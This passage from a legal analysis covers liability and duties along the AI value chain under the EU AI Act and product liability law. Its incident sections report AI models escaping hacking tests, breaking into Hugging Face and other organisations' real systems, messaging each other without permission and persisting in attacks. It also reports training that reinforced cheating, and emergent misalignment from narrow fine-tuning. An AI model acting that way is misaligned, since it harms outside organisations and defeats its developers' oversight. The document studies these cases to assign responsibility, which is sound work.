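In the last row, the company hasn't written any code or changed any settings, and it is using the same chatbot that it used to write its adverts. But Schnurr thinks that putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would likely count as changing its purpose, which makes the deployer the provider. The company would then have to meet all the obligations in Article 16, including risk management and technical documentation, for a system it rents.

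A court would probably not let a company avoid becoming a provider by relying on the definition of intended purpose. Article 3 defines it as the use that the provider intends, according to its own instructions, sales materials and documentation, so a customer who ignores the instructions hasn't obviously changed it. But if courts accepted that argument, the third route would hardly ever apply to deployers. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when one HR manager uses the system this way once, or only when the company decides to hire this way regularly.

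### What the first provider still owes

When somebody else takes over as provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but still has to cooperate closely with the new one. The Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, for instance for testing. The law still protects trade secrets and intellectual property, so the new provider can't demand everything.

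The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. (The drafting is clumsy. Read literally, the exception switches off the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. The rest of the wording suggests that lawmakers meant only the duty to cooperate.)

Draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 would make this exception very important. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, they would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms would not be enough if the materials elsewhere indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

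The haulage company's role would then depend on documents it didn't write. If the chatbot's seller never properly excluded recruitment, the chatbot was high-risk from the start, the seller is its provider and the company is a deployer. If the seller did exclude recruitment, the company becomes the provider when it uses the chatbot to rank the applicants. But a seller that has excluded high-risk uses has very likely also met the condition for refusing to cooperate, in which case the company would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to perform them.

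That may be fair, since a customer who ignores the seller's terms can't expect the seller's help. But a company of sixty people can't document and assess a model it has no way to inspect, so for such a firm the rule is in effect a ban on using the chatbot for hiring. It would be kinder to state that ban explicitly. The duty to cooperate would still be useful when a company rebrands or modifies a system that was already high-risk, but it would be of little use for general chatbots.

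### Suppliers of models, tools and components

The provider of a high-risk system usually depends on parts from other companies. Article 25(4) requires the provider to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

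This is the only part of Article 25 that applies to ordinary tool providers, and it fits them badly. Schnurr points out that an agent may connect to a web service for the first time while running. The service's owner may not know that its search engine or database has become part of a high-risk system, and the agent's provider can hardly negotiate a written agreement with the owner. The open-source exemption doesn't solve this, because a free service is not usually under an open-source licence.

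Long supply chains cause a similar problem. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires an agreement between the high-risk provider and each supplier, including suppliers it has never dealt with and perhaps can't identify. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the provider makes agreements with its direct suppliers and each supplier gets what it needs from its own suppliers. He finds some support in one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles), which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". He would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system and normally let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms.

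A chain of contracts is more workable than dozens of separate negotiations. Limiting the duty to direct contracts is more debatable because, as Schnurr acknowledges, the Act has no explicit rule on what suppliers further up must pass down. If one party in the chain negotiates badly, the information goes no further. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series in which his paper appears. Such companies would gain from a narrow duty, although the paper's conclusions are his own.

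His test lets a provider request more information the more an input shapes the system's risks, which seems sensible. If the letting assistant had been high-risk, the test would have justified asking the records company whether its confirmation box covered requests from other software, and asking would probably have saved the tenancy.

In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission said it would issue guidelines in 2026 on value-chain responsibilities, substantial modification, and the duties of providers and deployers. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reported that the Commission published its promised transparency guidelines on 20 July. The value-chain guidelines had not appeared by early December 2026, apparently not even in draft. The amended Act requires the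 Commission to write them but sets no deadline (*Article 96*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

### Where agents fit badly

The Act was designed around a system with a fairly stable purpose, a provider who tests it and an organisation that uses it. Agents fit each of these assumptions less well.

A person who runs an agent for private purposes is not a deployer. Suppose a man tells his agent to sell his old furniture, and it pesters forty neighbours and publishes one of their addresses. He chose the task and gave the agent access to his accounts, but Article 26 would not apply to him even if the system were high-risk. Excluding private individuals made sense when a careless user could do little more than generate poor text, but it makes less sense when that user can send software out to deal with other people. Extending the duties to private users isn't attractive either, because few people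 could follow a compliance programme at home, and ordinary negligence law still applies to them. When an employee instructs an agent at work, the duties fall on the employer.

Tool providers are in a similar position. In the letting case, the records company's choices mattered as much as anything the model developer did, yet the Act would not directly require that company to make its software safe for agents. At most, the company would have to help the provider of a high-risk AI system if asked.

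The harder problem for the Act is that some risks, as in the letting case, appear only in a particular combination of model, tools and setting. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, but a second, with improved models and better oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its good results in Anthropic's offices were a poor guide to how it would perform at the newspaper. This is only one informal experiment, but the result is awkward for a law that relies heavily on assessment before release.

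Schnurr gives the example of a financial advice agent that combines separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each with its own model. The interaction between these agents can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone.

The Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for checking the whole system. This improves on the letting case, where everyone could assume that somebody else had checked. But the requirements suit simpler systems. Providers must declare how accurate a high-risk system is, and *Regulating AI Agents* objects that many of an agent's tasks have no correct answer to measure against. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, and reasonable officials would disagree about the result.

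Model providers do part of this work under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing compliance. It asks providers of the most capable models to test them with tools and over sequences of actions, as they would be used in an agent. But every such provider must examine only four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tests for these risks are unlikely to reveal that an assistant misreads holiday emails.

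Supervision can also be split. After the Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises a system when the same corporate group makes both the system and its general-purpose model. If another company builds the system, a national authority usually supervises it while the Commission supervises the model. An agent failure caused by how the model and tools interact could therefore involve two authorities, each seeing only part of the problem.

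### Four reasons for giving a duty to someone

Knowing why the Act gives a duty to one party and not another helps when its rules don't cover a case. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) identifies four principles behind the allocation.

First, each party should answer for what it controls. Model developers choose the training data and the built-in safety measures, while deployers choose who uses the system and for what. Teichmann uses this to explain why the Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, whose developers can't control what happens after release. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the developer had control when it decided to release the model, and a party that deliberately gives up control should still answer for that decision.

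Under a foreseeability standard, a risk is the responsibility of whoever can anticipate it. A developer can foresee that a language model might produce disinformation or malware. An employer is better placed than the developer to foresee that a hiring tool might discriminate against people applying to work there.

Under the benefit principle, those who profit from AI should carry some of the cost of making it safe. Teichmann argues that if automated credit scoring saves a bank money, the bank should spend part of the saving on compliance. Otherwise it could use the system recklessly and point to the provider's certificate.

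Capability concerns who can do the work. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients, which the developer can't do for every hospital. But the hospital can't retrain the model, and a small firm that fine-tunes a model can't fix the model's basic faults.

Control and foreseeability closely match what someone tracing responsibility would ask about each party's position when it made its choices. Benefit is a less familiar factor. Earning a great deal from a risky use is a decent reason to expect more precautions from a company, though it doesn't show that anyone did something wrong. Considering capability prevents the other three factors from creating duties that nobody could perform.

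Teichmann suggests using the principles in grey areas, by asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can fix it. This works well when one party meets both conditions. The haulage company is a counterexample to his further claim that the framework gives no party tasks beyond its reach and lets none escape by blaming another. The company controls the decision to rank applicants, can foresee unfair results and benefits from the time saved, but it has almost no capability to assess the model. Three of the principles point to the company and the fourth to the chatbot's seller, which may have excluded itself through well-drafted terms. Teichmann does not rank the principles, so they don't settle which of the two is responsible.

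### Duties without compensation

The AI Act sets duties but does not itself award compensation. If the haulage company's chatbot ranks a good driver last because it misread a gap in her employment, she gets nothing from any fine the company pays. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that deployers must tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, so she should at least learn that the company used the chatbot.

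The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let a court presume that a breach of certain duties caused the harm, unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the driver would have to prove her case under other law, such as national rules on negligence, discrimination or data protection. A breach of the Act could help her show what the company's role required of it, but she would still have to show that the breach caused her to lose the job.

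## Model developers: training, testing and release

A model developer makes its choices before anyone else in the chain, usually without knowing whom they will affect. In the letting case, its decision to train the model not to ask questions helped to put a stranger in a tenant's flat. The tenant can claim against the developer only in negligence or under the law on defective products. The developer's liability then depends largely on what it supplied and how much control it kept.

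### What only the developer can arrange

The developer picks the training data and decides which behaviour to reward, and nobody further down the chain can redo that training. The developer can also reward the wrong thing without noticing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which AI agents increasingly tried to cheat at their tasks. The training reinforced the cheating, which may have made a later model more likely to break rules. An integrator building on such a model could not know this unless the developer disclosed it.

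Developers also test models in ways their customers can't. They turn off a model's safeguards and set it difficult tasks, such as breaking into practice systems, to find out the most it could do in the wrong hands. The developer decides how much of this to include in the documentation, and most integrators will never learn more than that.

Developers train some safeguards into the model itself, such as refusing certain requests. Other safeguards surround the model, including standing instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitors that check the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

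This is one reason the form of release matters. A developer can host a model on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run.

| After release, can the developer... | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| see how people use the model? | Yes, as far as its privacy terms allow | No |
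| tighten the surrounding safeguards? | Yes, for every customer at once | No, whoever runs the model controls them |
| cut off a customer? | Yes | No, though it may sue over a breach of the licence |
| withdraw the model? | Yes | No, the copies remain |

A developer that publishes weights has made nearly all its choices by release day, so tracing its responsibility focuses on its testing, its warnings and its decision to publish. A developer that hosts its model keeps making choices after release. For example, if the letting assistant ran on a hosted model and other customers had reported wrongful cancellations in June, the developer would have to explain why the model was still making the same mistake in late July.

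Hosting also creates a risk, because the developer can replace the model overnight and change how every product built on it behaves, even if no integrator has edited its code.

### When a supplier answers for somebody else's product

A model inside another company's product is legally a lot like a component. American courts have long had to decide when the maker of a part must pay for harm done by the finished product, and their component-parts doctrine is fairly kind to suppliers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes a supplier liable in two situations:

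- The component was defective in itself, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and so caused the harm.

Under this doctrine, a federal appeals court held in 1996 that DuPont was not liable for jaw implants that had broken down inside patients. Another company, Vitek, had used DuPont's Teflon in the implants. DuPont had not designed them, and Teflon was suitable for many other purposes. If DuPont were liable, the supplier of a material with hundreds of uses would have to become an expert in all its customers' trades.

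A general-purpose model has even more uses than Teflon, so it is often hard to say whether the model itself is defective. A model that acts without waiting for confirmation is dangerous for managing tenancies but convenient for renaming holiday photographs. The comparison with raw materials is limited, though, because Vitek could measure in a laboratory how Teflon wore, whereas an integrator can't inspect a hosted model's training, and the supplier can change the model after the sale.

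*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, adapts the law on component suppliers to AI. It recommends that courts consider five factors:

- the relative expertise of the parties
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which the system is used
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular uses and risks
- how far each party participated in the harmful outcome

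Most of these factors favour the developer in the letting case. The integrator knew more about tenancy software and could have added a confirmation step far more cheaply than the developer could have retrained a model. The developer had no particular reason to think about flats. The factors would count against the developer if the harm came from something that training produces and that is hard to correct in a product, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever a distressed person says.

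*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the doctrine on a language model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and support to the product.

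In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. She ruled that Garcia had alleged enough about Google's part in integrating its model into the app. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations.

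At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Garcia never got the chance to prove hers at trial, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms. The case shows that a component claim against a model developer can survive a motion to dismiss, but no jury decided whether the model was defective. Google's alleged involvement was also unusually close. A developer that sells access to thousands of companies participates much less in the design of their products.

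### The EU's revised product liability rules

Judge Conway had to decide whether an app was a product. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles this by expressly including software, whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers. Its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects a hobbyist but perhaps not a company that gives away its model's weights to attract paying customers.

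The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so somebody injured in 2027 will need to know when the developer released the model.

Liability is strict, but only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used exclusively for professional purposes are excluded. Even if the letting agency were in Dublin, the tenant would get nothing for her hotel, because hotel costs are not one of these kinds of damage.

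A model can be a component, because components can be intangible. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective and was included with that manufacturer's involvement or consent. The component's maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. This defence is close to the American doctrine, and the letting developer would raise it by pointing to the missing confirmation step.

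Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people can rightly expect, or less safe than the law demands. Courts look at the instructions, the reasonably foreseeable uses, the other products that people will connect to it and the applicable safety requirements, among other things. *Law at the Speed of AI* points to another consideration in the list, which is the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after it goes on the market. The maker of Matthias's self-adjusting lift could therefore no longer defend itself simply by saying that the lift had changed since it left the factory. (The executive would still lose, since a missed meeting isn't damage of the right kind.)

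A manufacturer that keeps control of a product after selling it is much more exposed to liability. Control includes being able to supply software updates. Courts usually judge a product's safety as of the day it went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control, they judge it as of the day that control ended. The manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the product went on the market if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

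A developer that hosts its model keeps control of it, so the developer remains exposed to liability for as long as it runs the model. Liability is less clear when a developer publishes the weights, because it can release a safer version but cannot install it on other people's computers. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that counts as an ability to supply updates. Separate rules cover other companies' changes to the model, the evidence a claimant needs and claims against several defendants.

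Even under strict liability, manufacturers normally have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. The defence depends on what anybody could have discovered, so a developer that missed a defect because it didn't look can't use it by arguing that nobody knows how to find every dangerous behaviour in a large model.

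The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace its product liability statute in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, and judges can only interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The same chatbot could therefore count as a product in one member state but not yet in another.

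### Models that broke out of their tests

Product liability law assumes that somebody supplied a product. In the most serious known accidents of 2026, the developers were still testing.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

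OpenAI had arranged nearly everything in the test. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public account that it ran the test in its own environment and left off the filters that would normally stop its models from hacking, to see the most they could do. The environment included another vendor's software, which had flaws nobody had known about, but OpenAI had chosen that software, as well as the models and the tasks.

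The choice of tasks mattered. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up, even on problems that looked impossible. When the agents began exchanging messages without permission, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. Giving possibly insoluble problems to a model that has learned never to stop looks like a bad arrangement.

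OpenAI had a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. In early July, the security team repaired the damage it understood and testing resumed, because the people leading the response didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen.

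In its August report, OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred". It had not extended its production safeguards to this test or run the monitors it already used on much of its other work. The monitoring system it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests in which its most capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

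These admissions would be very useful to anyone suing for negligence, because they show that the precaution existed, that OpenAI was using it elsewhere, and that it would probably have worked.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet, according to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude entered the real systems of three organisations. A third party's misconfigured test environment had a live internet connection, but Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without one. As usual in such tests, Anthropic had left off the safeguards that come with its released models.

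Anthropic changed its explanation of its cyber incidents over the summer. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company in July blamed the test set-up and errors in running it more than the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). In a later statement, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic still accepted a failure of operational security but also blamed the model's motivated reasoning and its willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of its task.

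The correction changes who is responsible for what. A badly configured environment is mainly the responsibility of whoever configured it, although Anthropic could have checked the connection before supplying a model without safeguards. That mistake explains how Claude reached real companies, but it doesn't fully explain why Claude kept attacking them. The rest of the explanation lies in Claude's training, which only Anthropic arranged. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate independently.

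Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its safeguards off, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. Because it gave the model access deliberately, it has more to explain about the setting than the evaluator who made a mistake, while Anthropic again has to explain the model.

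### Investigations in Europe

The incidents became the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

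The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing this in October. The exemption for testing before release fits OpenAI's prototype well, since nobody outside the company was supposed to use it. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI described only the prototype as "pre-release". Whatever the answer, it seems odd for a law about the risks of powerful models not to cover the stage when developers deliberately switch the safeguards off.

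### California's case against OpenAI

That exemption was not an obstacle for California. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the public shares.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is close to a tracing argument. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring. By his account, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that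 OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

These are allegations, and OpenAI's published account differs on at least one point. Bonta says OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. Even if OpenAI is right, more than a week had passed since its agents first got in.

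California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total would depend heavily on what the court counts as one violation. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if competitors have also lost control of their models, that is a weak defence. In early December the case was still at its beginning, and the court had not ruled on whether the claims were sound.

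Other states have taken smaller steps. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes a coalition of 15 states demanding answers, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August. Both offices said OpenAI had released or "unleashed" the model. The difference between releasing a model and losing control of it matters legally. OpenAI never supplied the prototype to anyone, so Hugging Face could hardly sue over it as a defective product and would need a claim based on OpenAI's conduct, such as negligence.

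### Carelessness or strict liability

The Trump administration wants to use liability in place of much AI regulation. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

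It is doubtful that current law makes model developers liable for harm their agents cause. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult when no human meant the agent to hack anyone. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned in comments to Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a human did it, and that current law could leave nobody liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Negligence law covers some of these cases, since a careless developer can be liable without intending any harm, but it doesn't cover those in which a developer took reasonable care and its model still hurt somebody.

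Two proposals in Congress differ on those cases. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have put forward a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

OpenAI's accident does little to distinguish the two proposals, because a developer that ignores warnings and leaves its monitors off would probably be liable under either. The choice matters more in a case like Anthropic's, if a court found that the developer had reasonably relied on a competent evaluator. Under a fault-based rule, the hacked companies would have to seek compensation from the evaluator. A strict liability rule could make the developer pay them and leave it to recover the money from the evaluator.

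Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the main doubt about negligence, which is that it may be inadequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders. A developer could then do everything a court would expect, and outsiders would still bear the remaining losses. They would also struggle to prove carelessness, because the developer holds the test results and the alerts.

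In 1980, Steven Shavell argued from the economics of law that negligence cases tend to concern how carefully someone did something, and rarely whether they should have done it so often, or at all. Under strict liability, by contrast, a developer has to weigh the cost of accidents each time it decides to run another dangerous test.

American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual test, the activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Letting hundreds of agents practise hacking with their safeguards off is uncommon. But copying data is not physical harm, so Hugging Face would struggle to meet the rest of the test unless a court or legislature extended the test.

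*Law at the Speed of AI*, however, warns that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the exposure. It makes this point about organisations that deploy agents, but a developer has the same problem on a larger scale, because one model may be inside thousands of products. Strict liability could also make the developer pay for other companies' mistakes. In the letting example, the developer would pay for harm caused by the lack of a confirmation step that it had no opportunity to add, and the integrator would have less reason to add one next time.

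That objection is strong when a model is inside someone else's product, but weak when a developer is running its own tests. When OpenAI tested its models, no choice by an integrator or customer came between OpenAI's decisions and the harm. Strict liability seems fair there, because OpenAI controlled the environment, could have stopped at any time and stood to gain from the results, while Hugging Face had not agreed to any of it. Once a developer has supplied its model to others, a rule based on defects and carelessness makes more sense, because the harm may depend on what the next company does to the model.

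## Fine-tuners and integrators: changing a model and building on it

In the letting case, the specialist firm that fine-tuned the model and the integrator that built the assistant came between the developer and the agency. Neither could see how the developer had trained the model. Their responsibility depends on what they changed and what they could have found out by testing.

### Four ways to change what a model does

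Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways of customising a model, from writing a careful prompt to training a new model on an old one's answers. Four kinds of change matter most here:

| Change | What the party decides | What it inherits unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Further training (fine-tuning) | The examples, the answers to reward, when to stop | Everything the model learned earlier, and how easily more training disturbs it |
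| System prompt: standing instructions that accompany every request | The task, the tone, the limits | How reliably the model follows instructions, especially conflicting ones |
| Retrieval: software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model | Which documents to include and how often to update them | Errors in the documents, and the model's tendency to guess when they lack the answer |
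| Software that lets the model act in steps | The tools and logins, and when the model must stop or ask | How readily the model acts without asking, and how each tool handles requests from software |

Only further training changes the model itself. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) treat prompts, tools and the surrounding software as changes to the system, because the model's weights stay the same.

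Changes to the system can still do a lot of damage. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a factory AI assistant that looks up an out-of-date maintenance manual, and a worker gets hurt as a result. Checking the assistant's answers against the manual would not catch the mistake, because the manual itself is wrong.

Fine-tuning is harder to inspect than the other changes. A company can reread its system prompt or its documents, but it can't see what training changed by reading the model's billions of parameters. The specialist firm could have checked every email in its training set without realizing that the model would stop considering other meanings of "giving notice".

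### When a change makes a new provider or manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the AI Act. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The system then needs a new assessment. The EU's general guidance on product rules allows the new provider to reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

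Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department starts using the software to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. If the vendor's assessment covered none of this, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer has made one if HR only retrains the software on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in a settings menu the vendor supplied, though either could change who gets an interview.

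Whether customers must reassess a system after changing it depends heavily on what the vendor chose to assess. A broad assessment leaves them free to make many changes that might require reassessment under a narrow one.

The definition also applies to each system separately. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's ward alarm sets its threshold using a risk score from a different vendor's software. That vendor releases a planned update that makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the alarm may now work less well, even though nobody has changed the alarm itself.

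The revised Product Liability Directive uses the same term to decide who is strictly liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. If product safety law sets a threshold for what is substantial, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
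- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The new manufacturer has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This defence works better for a van with a new tail lift than for a language model, because fine-tuning can change behaviour anywhere in the model, so it's hard to identify an unaffected part.

Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also be a new manufacturer under the directive. That would be simpler, but the Act defines substantial modification by reference to a conformity assessment, which an ordinary chatbot never undergoes. For such a chatbot, a court seems more likely to apply the directive's own two conditions. Suppose a company tunes a chatbot on human feedback that omits psychological warning signs, and the chatbot then encourages a user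 to harm himself. The company has increased the risk in a way the original manufacturer probably didn't foresee, so it would be a manufacturer. A fine-tuner that meets neither definition can still be liable in negligence.

### The one-third rule

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose and no conformity assessment to compare a change with, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use a different test. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the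 Act means.

The Commission gives an approximate formula for the training compute of many large language models:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

The number of operations needed to train a model, C, is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of which is 10²⁵.

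Fine-tuning this model on a billion tokens, which is a lot of text for a specialist product, would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations. That is below the line by a factor of more than 3,000. If the letting firm used 20,000 emails of 500 tokens each and went through them three times, it trained on 30 million tokens and was below the line by a factor of about 110,000.

The number of parameters cancels out, because the fine-tuner is training the same model. So the rule roughly tests how much text the fine-tuner used. To exceed the threshold, the letting firm would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens, or nearly seven billion emails.

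A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

A modifier that crosses the line has to provide technical documentation only for the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the new data. But the model in this example is large enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, so the modifier, as its new provider, would also have to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change those risks.

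It isn't always clear who modified a model. A customer may send its examples to a developer's fine-tuning service, and the developer then trains the model on its own computers and keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor.

### Small changes with large effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) mention "I am bored" as an example of an ordinary message that could trigger such answers.

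Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because narrow training produces bad behaviour well outside the subject of that training. At a few hundred tokens each, 6,000 examples come to around two million tokens. Training the model in the worked example on them would take less than a millionth of the compute set by the Commission's line.

Other narrow training data can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to misbehave in medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its subject, repeating each question eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

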